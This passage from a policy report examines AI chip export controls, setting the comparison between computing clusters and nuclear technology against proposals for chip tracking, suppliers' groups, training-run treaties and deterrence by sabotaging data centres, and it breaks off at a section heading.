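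For researchers, this was more disruptive than most chip controls. A German chemist who bought H100s in 2024 could have kept using them under every rule BIS has issued since. If she had built an analysis around Fable, she would have lost access to the model overnight and couldn't have rerun her earlier results to check them. A German postdoc at an American university would have lost access too, although he needed no licence to run calculations on the university's chips. American scientists also lost the models, which the government presumably didn't intend.

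The directive showed other governments that an ally could lose access to the best American models within days, although it was prompted by a reasonable fear of cyberattacks and wasn't meant to win concessions. Woodward and Rogoyski, whose paper has not been peer-reviewed, conclude that smaller countries should negotiate guarantees of access, run models on their own machines and keep open models as a backup. They don't think most countries can afford to train leading models themselves.

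The best open models are mostly Chinese, so every sudden withdrawal of an American model makes Chinese models more attractive, though they are only a partial substitute. In a British and American government test that Woodward and Rogoyski describe, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, broke through a simulated company network in one attempt out of ten, while the strongest American models succeeded in six or seven.

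Nobody can switch off a downloaded model from abroad, but its user still needs chips to run it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which fill 1,400 gigabytes even at 4 bits each. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone need 18 chips, which take up three standard servers. A Brazilian university that wanted to stop depending on American models would now need an American licence to buy the chips.

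## Whether computing clusters resemble nuclear technology

American officials call AI chips strategic, and some supporters of the controls go further, comparing the chips to enriched uranium or even nuclear weapons. These are separate claims, since by one careful definition AI chips are clearly strategic but nuclear weapons may hardly count as strategic.

### What makes an asset strategic

Ding and Dafoe (2020), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, call an asset strategic if a country needs its top leaders to look after it, because companies and individual military services won't do so well enough by themselves. They multiply three factors:

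Strategic level = importance × externality × nationalization

Importance is the asset's economic or military usefulness. An externality is an effect on people other than the decision-makers, such as a discovery that helps firms that didn't pay for it. Nationalization is the degree to which the externality benefits or harms one country and not its rivals; the term doesn't refer to state ownership here.

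Because the factors multiply, an asset that scores zero on any of them isn't strategic. Machine guns are important, but an army can easily buy them. Publications in basic science help many people who didn't fund them, but rivals can read them too. Ding and Dafoe note that even nuclear weapons may score low on externality if states already take all the weapons' effects into account.

Ding and Dafoe distinguish three kinds of externality. The cumulative logic applies when early leaders are hard to catch, as with aircraft engines. The infrastructure logic applies when benefits spread through the whole economy, as they did from railways. The dependency logic applies when an enemy could cut off something that has few suppliers and few substitutes. Their example is nitrates for explosives, of which Chile produced almost 80 per cent when Britain blockaded Germany in the First World War. But a dependency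 can end. German chemists learned to make nitrates from air on a large scale, and the army fought on for four years.

All three logics apply to computing clusters. Few firms can supply the chips. A cluster that trains a good protein model also helps drug companies that didn't pay for it. A lead might also last, since Anthropic thinks the United States and its allies could "lock in" an advantage of 12 to 24 months in the most capable AI. The doubtful factor is nationalization, or how far a country can keep the benefits from its rivals. Abiri argues that AI capabilities spread too fast for any country to keep a durable lead. If he is right, clusters are just as important but less strategic, because rivals soon share the benefits.

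Ding and Dafoe consider infrastructure the most important logic for AI and think dependency has had too much attention. They also warn that the logics can conflict. American firms had about half the world market for chipmaking tools when they wrote, so blocking sales would exploit China's dependence but also send customers to Japanese and European competitors. This kind of conflict partly explains why Amodei and Huang disagree. Both rely on the cumulative logic, but Amodei wants to protect a lead in AI models and Huang wants to protect a lead in chips. Selling chips to China may help one lead while hurting the other.

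Calling a whole industry strategic can also lead to bad policy. In 1986 the US government negotiated limits on imports of machine tools of every kind, although Japan dominated only some kinds, such as grinders for ceramics. The limits held back new suppliers in Belgium, Denmark, Italy and Spain that were making the United States less dependent on Japan. "Compute" is a similarly broad label, covering both a professor's eight chips and a cluster of 100,000.

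### What Amodei and Huang said

In an interview with Bloomberg in Davos in January 2026, Amodei said of the decision to allow H200 sales, "It's a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea." eWeek's *Davos 2026* (2026) gives a longer version, in which the seller also boasts that Boeing made the casings, a joke aimed at the argument that the sales are good for American technology. Semafor's *Anthropic* (2026) reported that he had "equated" the two, which is stronger than "a bit like". Nvidia, whose chip sales he was criticising, was by then a major investor in Anthropic.

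Huang has rejected such comparisons at least twice. In the spring of 2026, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel misquoted Amodei's remark to him, and Huang answered that comparing AI to anything Patel had just mentioned was "lunacy". When Patel compared computing power to enriched uranium instead, Huang called that "a lousy analogy". According to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang slams 'stupid' analogy comparing GPUs to nuclear weapons*, he called the analogy "stupid" in a talk to Stanford students.

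Huang's main reason for rejecting the comparison was that an Nvidia product is "a chip that they can make themselves". China can make AI chips, but Huawei's total output provides only a small fraction of the computing power of Nvidia's. Patel also argued that a chip "is not a nuclear weapon, but it enables a weapon of a kind", since enough chips can train and run a model that breaks into other countries' computers. Huang replied that the same reasoning would justify restricting ordinary processors, memory or electricity. That is a better objection, because supporters of the comparison then have to explain what makes AI chips special. Patel answered that the United States already restricts technology for making the most advanced memory, but that doesn't settle where the restrictions should stop.

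Scholars are divided too. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium". The political scientist Michael Horowitz, whom Ding and Dafoe quote, thinks AI has more in common with electricity or the internal combustion engine than with a weapon. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) argues that AI resembles nuclear technology in its possible consequences but not in its physics. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history and concludes that the comparison can be useful even where it fails, because governments can learn from the differences which policies not to copy.

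### Uranium, enrichment plants and bombs

People who compare computing to nuclear technology may be likening chips to fissile material (the uranium or plutonium that sustains a chain reaction), clusters to enrichment plants, or advanced AI to the bomb. Amodei's remark likens a chip to a finished weapon. That skips several steps, because a buyer of H200s still has to build a cluster, train a model and find a harmful use for it.

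Comparisons between AI and nuclear technology differ on which parts correspond. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), by Haydn Belfield, compares training a model to enriching uranium, with chips as the uranium. *Superintelligence Strategy* compares enrichment to the manufacture of chips. A chip is arguably more like a centrifuge than like uranium. It stays in the data centre and turns data into model weights, much as a centrifuge stays in the plant and processes whatever its owner feeds it, while the uranium goes into the bomb. On this reading, ASML and TSMC resemble suppliers of centrifuge parts, and the weights are the dangerous product.

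*Superintelligence Strategy* also argues that computing power determines an AI system's abilities much as the quantity of fissile material influences a bomb's yield. The bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki illustrate this poorly. The Hiroshima bomb held about 64 kilograms of enriched uranium and exploded with the force of about 15,000 tonnes of TNT. The Nagasaki bomb held only about 6 kilograms of plutonium but was more powerful because its design was much more efficient. Better methods make a similar difference in AI.

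### Property by property

The table compares the properties that matter most for control.

| Property | Nuclear technology | AI computing |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers | Four companies do nearly all commercial enrichment, but many countries have uranium ore | One company makes the most advanced lithography machines, and one foundry makes most AI chips |
| Electricity | About 30 kilowatts to enrich one bomb's worth of uranium in a year | About 1 megawatt for 758 H100s, and hundreds of megawatts for the largest sites |
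| Useful life | Half of any plutonium-239 remains after 24,100 years | Companies usually write off AI chips over five or six years |
| Better methods | 6 kg of plutonium in the Nagasaki bomb; 4 kg can now be enough | Compute needed for the same language-model performance halves about every eight months |
| Sign of military purpose | Most reactor fuel is below 5 per cent uranium-235; weapons use about 90 per cent | None in the chip itself |
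| Ownership | States own the material in weapons, and both states and companies own power plants | Companies had about 80 per cent of AI supercomputer performance in 2025 |
| Threshold | A bare sphere of weapons-grade uranium needs about 50 kg to sustain a chain reaction | No known equivalent |
| Copying the product | Every bomb needs new material | Copying weights costs almost nothing, but running them takes chips |

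The comparison works best for suppliers. According to AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, only ASML has ever manufactured an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, so advanced chipmaking is even more concentrated than uranium enrichment. But nuclear history also shows that officials can overestimate scarcity. In the 1940s the United States and Britain tried to buy up the world's good uranium ore, and General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb project, thought the Soviet Union might need twenty years to build a bomb. It took four years, and uranium turned out to be plentiful, as Ding and Dafoe point out. It is much harder to find a substitute for a lithography machine than for uranium ore, but officials can make the same mistake about the machines.

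Large clusters are easier to detect than modern enrichment plants because they use far more power. Enriching enough uranium for one bomb takes about 5,000 separative work units, the standard measure of enrichment. A modern centrifuge plant uses around 50 kilowatt-hours per unit, or 250,000 in total. Over a year, that averages about 30 kilowatts, roughly what three servers with eight H100s each draw at full power. Belfield's example of a data centre, an Amazon campus beside a nuclear power station, is designed for 960 megawatts, about 32,000 times as much.

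But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that power readings alone can't distinguish AI training from climate simulation or molecular dynamics, and that nobody has published an error rate for detecting AI training this way. Smaller training runs hardly stand out. BLOOM, a large open language model from 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day in training, an average of 150 kilowatts. A government could therefore find the largest clusters from their electricity use, but it would miss most scientific ones and might mistake a weather centre for an AI company. Inspectors can identify uranium more easily because it is radioactive and leaves traces that they can collect and analyse.

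Chips lose value much faster than fissile material. A stock of plutonium-239 shrinks by 0.03 per cent in ten years. Measured by total processing performance (TPP), 1,000 Nvidia A100s from 2020 provide as much low-precision computing as 92 B300s from 2025. A ban on chip sales therefore hurts more each year, whereas a state that already has plutonium can keep its bombs without buying more. For the same reason, a mistaken sale of chips does less lasting damage than a mistaken sale of plutonium.

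Better methods weaken limits on computing power far more quickly than they weakened limits on uranium enrichment. Early enrichment plants forced uranium gas through porous barriers and used about fifty times as much electricity per unit of enrichment as centrifuges do now. The industry took two to three decades to switch to centrifuges. If the compute needed for a given AI result halves every eight months, a fiftyfold saving takes less than four years. A limit that keeps a rival from building a dangerous model today will not keep it from building an equally capable one for long, though it may still keep the rival from building the best model of the day.

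### Whether there is a critical mass

A nuclear chain reaction has a physical threshold. Half a critical mass produces no explosion unless a better design compresses the material or reflects neutrons back into it. Training an AI model has no such threshold. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Ten thousand H100s running at 40 per cent of their peak 16-bit rate would reach that total in about 29 days, and a thousand would take about 290. Lawmakers chose the 10²⁵ figure, and Ansari reports proposals to raise it tenfold.

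Older chips can also substitute for newer ones. One speaker in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* describes total computing power as chip quality times quantity, but cautions that this works only for reasonably modern chips. The chips must have enough memory to hold the model and fast enough connections to work together. But several servers are enough to run even a very large open model, so these requirements wouldn't stop a government.

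Huang rejects the nuclear comparison, yet his argument depends on a threshold beyond which more chips make little difference. He told Patel that China already has more than enough computing power for the cyberattacks Patel feared. Patel, who defended the uranium comparison, replied that there is no threshold and that every extra chip helps. The evidence on scientific computing favours Patel's view, since results improve gradually as computing power grows. It also implies that each extra chip adds less than the one before, so a small sale does only a little harm, which is hardly true of selling a nuclear weapon.

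AI might still have something like a critical mass if systems with enough computing power begin to improve themselves without people, as Amodei fears. Nobody knows whether that point exists or where it would lie.

### What the comparison gets right

Supporters' argument requires only that a dangerous technology depends on a physical input which few firms can make and governments can restrict, even if chips differ from uranium in other ways. Ansari similarly summarises the usual case for regulating computing power, which is that governments can detect it, deny people access to it and measure it much better than they can with algorithms or data.

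Nuclear controls also worked better than many people expected. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Alliances and domestic politics explain much of this, because countries such as Germany and Japan could have built bombs and chose not to. But restrictions on material and equipment delayed several other countries, and a delay can be useful even if the technology eventually spreads.

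The comparison with North Korea is also slightly better than it looks. North Korea has had nuclear weapons since 2006, so selling it more would add to an existing arsenal, just as selling H200s to China adds to an existing stock of computing power. But the remark is misleading because nuclear weapons have no ordinary civilian use, while researchers can use the same H200 to model a battery electrolyte and to screen drugs.

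### What the comparison gets wrong

Critics can accept that AI is dangerous and still object that the danger lies in how people use chips rather than in the chips themselves. Measuring uranium's enrichment shows whether it is suitable for a weapon. Reactor fuel is not, although producing it takes most of the work needed to reach weapons grade. No measurement of an H100 reveals whether its owner will train a hacking model or a weather model. A regulator who wants the same assurance about chips therefore has to examine what people do with them, which is much more intrusive than measuring uranium.

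A trained AI model is also easier to copy than a nuclear weapon. Hatz reports that Sastry and colleagues, in their own work on governing compute, raise the objection that releasing trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine controls on hardware. The weights of the Chinese model Kimi K3 take up 1,400 gigabytes, which fit on a portable drive and could be copied over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in little more than three hours. Someone who stole weights would still need chips to run them, just as someone who stole a bomb design would still need plutonium, but AI chips, unlike plutonium, are on sale in many countries.

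China also differs from the countries that nuclear export controls were mainly meant to stop. It already has nuclear weapons, advanced AI and a chip industry, which makes it more like the Soviet Union of the 1940s than a small state starting from nothing. According to one study in Hatz's review, the Soviet Union rejected the first American plan for international control because it would have preserved American dominance. China's complaints about the chip rules sound similar.

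Countries regularly trade enriched uranium as reactor fuel, contrary to what Patel and Huang both assumed. Patel told Huang that "we don't want to send enriched uranium anywhere", and Huang objected only that chips are different. Russia provided about a quarter of the enrichment that American power companies bought in 2023, before Congress restricted the trade. The United States has had a nuclear trade agreement with China since 1985, and four reactors designed by the American company Westinghouse began operating there in 2018. Treating chips like enriched uranium would mean selling many of them under conditions and refusing to sell the rest.

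### Policies that don't depend on a close resemblance

Some policies make sense even if the nuclear comparison is only partly right. Controls on lithography machines and advanced memory rely only on the fact that very few firms can make them, which is true whether or not chips resemble uranium. Tighter protection against the theft of model weights also makes sense, and the argument for it is stronger than in the nuclear case because weights are so easy to copy.

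Rules that concentrate on very large clusters are reasonable because these clusters are easy to find, can train the most capable models, and belong to few laboratories. But officials would have to choose a size limit, knowing that better methods will soon let smaller clusters do the same work. Governments face this problem much less with fissile material, which lasts for thousands of years and has a critical mass that physicists can calculate.

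The partial resemblance between computing clusters and nuclear technology does not support a ban on selling small numbers of chips to civilian laboratories. A few kilograms of plutonium can destroy a city, while eight H100s can't train a leading AI model in any useful time. The military argument for such a ban may still be sound if the laboratory works with the armed forces, but it has to depend on what the laboratory does.

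The nuclear comparison also does not show that the state should own large clusters. A 1946 American law gave the government ownership of all fissile material at a time when almost nobody else had any. Companies now own most AI computing, and Hatz lists their role among the differences that researchers mention most often. Governments can still inspect or license private clusters, as they do private nuclear power stations.

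### Secrecy and open science

Nuclear secrecy began among physicists. From 1939 Leo Szilard urged colleagues not to publish their work on fission, though Hatz cites a study that found his success limited or ambiguous. Secrecy sometimes helped, as in 1940, when American physicists withheld measurements showing that pure graphite could slow neutrons in a reactor, while German physicists tested impure graphite and turned to scarce heavy water. But secrecy also gave information away. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing on fission, concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin.

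The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made most information about atomic weapons, fissile material and nuclear power secret from the moment anyone produced it. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because no official has to classify it. The Act also stopped the United States from sharing most of its work with Britain, its wartime partner. Britain repeated much of that work and tested its own bomb in 1952. Congress relaxed the rules for nuclear power in 1954.

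Secrecy did clearer harm to fusion research. Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States worked in secret for years on confining hot plasma with magnets. When they disclosed their research at a Geneva conference in 1958, their physicists found that they had tried similar machines and run into similar instabilities. The United States kept much of its work on laser fusion secret until the 1990s because the physics overlaps with that of hydrogen bombs. The duplicated work was a loss, though nobody can say how much faster fusion would have advanced in the open.

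Some nuclear export controls still affect ordinary scientists. Medical physicists and reactor designers use MCNP, a program from Los Alamos National Laboratory that simulates how radiation travels through matter. Users have to apply for it individually, and American export law limits who can receive it. Many researchers instead use Geant4, an open program from an international collaboration that began at the physics laboratory CERN. A well-funded field can sometimes build its own substitute, but its scientists then spend years duplicating existing software.

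The same 1946 system also provided for scientific research. In August of that year, the government laboratory at Oak Ridge sent its first radioactive isotopes to a cancer hospital in St Louis, and it began supplying foreign researchers the next year. One member of the Atomic Energy Commission, Lewis Strauss, opposed a shipment to a Norwegian defence laboratory, but the programme continued. Officials could allow these shipments because nobody can build a bomb from such small quantities. The same reasoning could justify an exemption for laboratories that want a few AI chips, provided that buyers can't combine many small orders into a large cluster.

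The harm to open science depends on whether a government controls only the machines or also the knowledge. A licence for a large cluster needn't stop its owner from publishing, and American rules still exclude published research. A "born secret" rule for AI would do far more damage. If it covered methods that make training more efficient, it could catch a chemist who finds a better way to train a force model, because the same method may work for language models. The rule might also fail to keep the methods from a rival. Hatz reviews a study of the wartime bomb project by Toby Ord, who points out that Soviet spies got through the security at Los Alamos. Other researchers in the review warn that secrecy also damages a government's deliberations and the trust it needs to cooperate with rivals.

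Supporters of hardware controls usually prefer to restrict chips rather than knowledge, since chips are easier to control. Falling compute requirements would make this approach harder. Suppose a government wanted to license every cluster able to train a certain kind of model, starting with a limit of 12 million TPP. If the compute required halved every eight months, the government would have to lower the limit to 1.5 million within two years. The lower limit would have covered the clusters that trained the protein model OpenFold3-preview 2 and the materials models UMA-M and PET, all of which the original limit would have missed.

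## Nuclear-style controls proposed for computing power

Governments built the nuclear control system over several decades, starting with secrecy in the 1940s and later adding inspections, suppliers' agreements and treaties. Researchers and politicians have proposed a version of nearly every part of it for AI chips. Some would work better than the nuclear originals because chips are easier to count than uranium, but others depend on technology that doesn't exist yet or on trust between the United States and China.

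### A suppliers' group

In May 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor supplied by Canada, which India had promised to use only for peaceful purposes. Seven supplier states, including the Soviet Union, soon began meeting in London to agree on what they would sell and on what terms. Their Nuclear Suppliers Group now has 48 members. It keeps a "trigger list" of goods that members sell only if the buyer accepts international inspection, and a second list of goods that also have ordinary industrial uses. When one member refuses to sell something on the second list, the others are supposed to consult it before selling the same thing to that buyer.

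The countries that supply chips and chipmaking tools have no equivalent of the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The United States, the Netherlands and Japan coordinated their controls on tools in private talks in 2023, but each country writes and interprets its own list. The Wassenaar Arrangement, the obvious existing forum, covers goods with military uses, but it works by consensus, so Russia, as a member, can block decisions. Taiwan, where TSMC makes most AI chips, belongs to neither organisation because most governments don't recognise it as a state. A formal chip suppliers' group would therefore have to admit Taiwan under another name, and China would object. Informal coordination avoids this problem, but the partners have no agreed way to settle disputes.

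The Match Act, one of the bills attached to the American defence act, would pressure allies rather than seek their agreement. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) describes it as compelling allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China. An earlier version banned foreign toolmakers from servicing restricted machines in China, but Eastland reports that after late changes they could do so with American permission. The Dutch toolmaker ASML expects about 20 per cent of its 2026 revenue to come from China, so the Dutch would bear much of the cost of an American policy.

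Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group have also departed from its rules. In 2008 they exempted India under heavy American pressure, and China has built reactors in Pakistan since joining in 2004. The group has survived partly because almost any country can buy from its members by accepting inspections. A chip suppliers' group enforcing the present policy would not give China that option, because Chinese companies could not buy Nvidia's best chips even if they accepted inspections. It would be more like CoCom, the Cold War committee that withheld computers from communist countries, than the nuclear group.

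### Counting chips and checking where they are

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) audits nuclear plants much as an accountant audits a warehouse. Its inspectors compare the operator's records with their own measurements and calculate

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency back up their accounting of nuclear material with cameras, seals and dust samples. The agency tries to detect the loss of 8 kilograms of plutonium, roughly enough for a bomb. This is hard in a large plant that handles plutonium as liquid and powder. If 8,000 kilograms pass through in a year and the measurements are off by 1 per cent, the error is 80 kilograms.

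Chips can be counted exactly, so the same calculation should give zero. For Megaspeed's imports, it leaves about 50,000 chips missing, which measurement error cannot explain. The failure was that no independent party had been doing this calculation all along.

Ansari assessed 20 ways to monitor and control AI hardware and rated how close each was, as of April 2026, to being used. The table lists eight.

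| Method | What it could establish | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' billing records | Who rented how many chips, and for how long | Works now | Misses chips that users own |
| Physical inspection | Whether chips are where the owner reported | Works now | Takes many people and can't be continuous |
| Software that classifies computing jobs | Whether a job is AI training | Works now if the operator cooperates | Nobody has tested it systematically against disguised jobs |
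| Location checks by signal delay | Roughly where a chip is | Near-term | An owner with enough equipment might fake the answers |
| Chip registry | Who should have each chip | Near-term | Relies on owners to report resales |
| Tamper-resistant counters on the chip | How many operations it has done | Needs research | Years from widespread use |
| Cryptographic proof of training | How a developer trained a given model | Needs research | No secure and efficient method yet |
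| Joint approval of training runs by several governments | That every party agreed to a run | Speculative | No prototype |

Location checks time a chip's reply to a trusted server, which sends a coded message that only that chip can answer. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets a reply four milliseconds after sending the message, the chip is therefore at most 600 kilometres away. It could be in Johor but not in Beijing, where the round trip would take at least 30 milliseconds. A slow reply proves little, since the network may be busy. Researchers whom Ansari cites estimate that a worldwide system would cost under $1 million over several years, and H100s already have the secure circuitry it needs.

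A location check would help against smuggling but not against renting, because a chip in Johor would show the same location whether the person using it was in Kuala Lumpur or Shenzhen.

To learn what a chip is doing, an inspector needs something like the job-classifying software, which identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy in tests. At that accuracy, most of its alarms can still be false where AI training is rare. Suppose a scientific computing centre runs 1,000 jobs, of which 20 are AI training and the rest are simulations, and the software misclassifies 5 per cent of each. It would flag 19 of the 20 training jobs but also 49 simulations, so nearly three-quarters of its alarms would be false. Even a correct alarm may only mean that a chemist is training a model of battery materials.

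Counting operations on the chip itself would be more informative. The H100 already has counters for this, but Nvidia designed them to find faults, and an owner who controls the chip's software could probably falsify their readings. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop tamper-resistant versions, which would then take four more years to spread widely. By then, many more countries may make good chips.

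The hardware doesn't have to be tamper-proof. A government with a specialist laboratory could alter a chip's circuits, but doing so to thousands of chips would be extremely expensive. Ansari therefore recommends designing the hardware so that tampering leaves evidence, as it does with IAEA seals. The greater danger is a back door inserted during design or manufacturing, because it would affect every chip of that type.

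### The Chip Security Act

The American bill closest to nuclear accounting is the Chip Security Act, which was awaiting a final vote in early December 2026. It would require exported chips to be tracked and chipmakers to notify the government if they suspected diversion, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) examines the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March. The Commerce Department could choose among several mechanisms, including location signals and "periodic on-site audits", and would have up to a year to impose one. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that a company warned of an audit can move its chips beforehand, and that nuclear inspectors rely on short notice for this reason. The objection is fair, although the same wording would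 still allow the department to order surprise audits.

The industry's main trade body called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. Congressman Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, later said that staff from Nvidia, a member of that body, had privately told him the company could do the tracking. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the staff never put this in writing and Nvidia did not comment.

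Nvidia's actions soon supported Foster's account. On 30 November it announced that cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting AI chips would have to install Fleet Intelligence, its free program for verifying a chip's identity and location. The program already monitors more than 100,000 chips, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026), but Megaspeed alone imported more chips than that program monitors. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* says Nvidia hasn't announced any penalty for customers who refuse.

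Under such a system, the seller would check its customers on behalf of its own government, whereas the IAEA works for about 180 member states and inspects with the consent of the country concerned. A Malaysian official might accept an American location check as a condition of buying chips, but the check would not assure a Chinese official about what American companies were doing with their own chips.

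### Access in return for inspection

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most countries agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections. In return, the treaty promises them "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge for peaceful uses, and the five recognised nuclear powers agreed to pursue disarmament. Hospitals and universities in dozens of countries received isotopes and research reactors under the treaty or the American programme that preceded it.

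The weakness of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is that civilian help can bring a country close to a bomb, and members can leave with three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006. Chips could in principle be safer to supply. Ansari describes a proposal for chips that drop to 1 per cent of their performance when their licences expire, so a country that left the agreement would soon lose most of its computing power. Uranium suppliers can't do anything similar. But a buyer would be giving a foreign government the power to restrict computing in its laboratories, and perhaps its hospitals and banks. One proposal would require several governments to agree before anyone used that power, though nobody has worked out the details.

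The AI Diffusion Rule came closest to such a bargain when it offered bigger chip quotas to governments that accepted American security conditions, but it guaranteed nothing to scientists in China. A guarantee for science might give each approved institution a fixed allowance. Suppose 100 Chinese laboratories each got 256 H100s, the number used to train the open protein model OpenFold3-preview 2. The total of 25,600 chips would be a very large gain for biology and materials science, but it would add only about 0.4 per cent to China's estimated stock of six million H100-equivalents, a negligible change in the balance of power.

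The difficulty is that someone could pool the laboratories' chips. In one building, those 25,600 chips could perform 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold for systemic risk, in about 11 days. The guarantee would need a registry, location checks and surprise visits to keep the chips apart. Ansari rates all three methods as working now or nearly ready, so the guarantee is one of the more practical ideas borrowed from nuclear policy.

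Scientists could also use chips at an international centre that awards computing time to research proposals, as observatories do with telescopes and national supercomputers already do. The nuclear precedent is the reserve of reactor fuel that the IAEA has kept in Kazakhstan since 2019 for countries whose supplier cuts them off for political reasons. The centre's staff could see which programs researchers ran, but the centre would be much less useful for confidential data. Access would also depend on the host country. A centre in Virginia could shut out its Chinese users overnight, so China would probably insist on a neutral country and a guarantee that the United States couldn't block repairs or replacement chips.

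### A treaty to limit training runs

A limit on AI training would raise the question of how to measure a rival's activity from outside, as a limit on nuclear tests did. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to test nuclear weapons larger than 150 kilotons underground. For years American officials accused the Soviets of cheating, partly because the American method of estimating an explosion's size from its seismic waves suited the rock in Nevada better than the rock at the main Soviet test site. The treaty took effect only in 1990, after each side had let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its test site.

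Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted such a treaty in full in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The institute, an American organisation, has warned for many years that AI much smarter than people could cause human extinction. A council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would run the agreement. The treaty would ban groups of more than 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside monitored facilities. It would divide training into three bands. The last column shows how long 16 H100s would take at 40 per cent of their peak 16-bit rate.

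| Operations used in training | Rule | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed | Up to 18 days |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring | 18 days to 5 years |
| More than 10²⁴ | Prohibited | More than 5 years |

The prohibited range starts far below the current frontier. By the figures Scher and colleagues use, training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much computation as the limit allows. People could keep using existing AI systems, but developers couldn't train new ones of that size.

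Most scientific models would remain legal under the draft. At the same 40 per cent rate, OpenFold3-preview 2 and UMA-M, Meta's large materials model, took between 1 and 2 × 10²³ operations each, so both would need approval. Each also used 256 chips at once, sixteen times the size limit, so the work would have to move to a monitored facility. A university department with three standard servers would also exceed the size limit and come under international inspection, even if it never trained anything dangerous.

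Limits on computing power aren't enough by themselves, because methods improve. Scher and colleagues would therefore also prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. They would enforce this partly through interviews and whistleblowers, because inspectors can't detect ideas by counting chips. This prohibition is the part of the proposal most likely to harm science because, like a "born secret" rule, it could apply to a chemist who improves a model of molecules. Scher and colleagues want the draft's restrictions to be narrow but expect they may have to widen them.

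A developer could also get around the cluster limit by linking several smaller clusters over the internet. Five clusters of 16 H100s would each be legal, and together they would do 10²⁴ operations in a year. Training one model this way used to be unworkable. Ansari reports that start-ups have now done it across continents for models with up to 10 billion weights, though it is unclear whether the method can keep up with the largest models. One researcher quoted by Ansari warns that lowering the limits further to block small AI systems "would significantly disrupt many non-nefarious academic and business AI use cases".

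Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would give up useful AI, end the American lead, risk leaking secrets to inspectors and create some openings for authoritarian abuse. They accept these drawbacks because they think even a 10 per cent chance of extinction is intolerable, and they expect that a halt might have to last for decades. Someone who thinks the chance is far lower, or that companies can solve the safety problems as they go, would see the agreement as trading decades of faster progress in medicine and materials science for protection against a remote danger. Refining the thresholds would not settle that disagreement. They also concede that the political will for the treaty doesn't exist, which seems undeniable at present.

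### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang assume instead that states won't trust one another enough for a treaty. They argue that a great power would sabotage any rival's attempt to build an AI capable of dominating it, first by spying and cyberattack and, if necessary, by bombing the data centre. Since every government knows this, none should dare to try. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

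In the Cold War, each side could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike, so neither gained by attacking first. The threat of sabotage, by contrast, works only if a government notices its rival's project in time to act, correctly judges that it is dangerous, and does enough damage to stop it before the rival succeeds.

Critics disputed each of these steps in 2025. Three RAND analysts, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, questioned whether the arrangement would be as stable as its proponents hoped. Jason Ross Arnold argued that governments can't observe AI progress well enough, so they might miss a secret project or attack a harmless one. Hendrycks and a colleague, Adam Khoja, answered that deterrence was still the best option available.

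Sabotage also tends to cause shorter delays than its planners want. Developers save copies of a model throughout training, so a cyberattack that stops a run may set them back by hours. Destroying the chips would set them back by months or years, but it is an act of war. Attacks on nuclear programmes have had mixed results. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and Iraq responded with a larger secret programme. The Stuxnet computer worm destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010, and Iran soon replaced them.

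Data centres have already been attacked. In early March 2026, during Iran's war with the United States and Israel, drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. Amazon reported structural damage, power failures and water damage from firefighting, and customers across the region lost services. Fars, an Iranian news agency close to the Revolutionary Guards, described the Bahrain attack as aimed at the site's support for enemy military activity. In April the Guards threatened Stargate UAE, the large AI campus that OpenAI and its partners are building in Abu Dhabi.

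These attacks show that cheap drones can disable an expensive data centre, and that at least one government regards such buildings as legitimate targets. They are weak evidence for deterrence by sabotage, because the sites Iran hit provided ordinary cloud services, the war had already begun, and there is no sign that Iran was trying to stop a dangerous AI from being trained. A scientist who rented computing there would still have lost access. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends building large AI data centres in remote places so that an attack would kill fewer people, but an attack on a shared cluster would stop all the work on it, including medical research.

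### The US-China dialogue on AI

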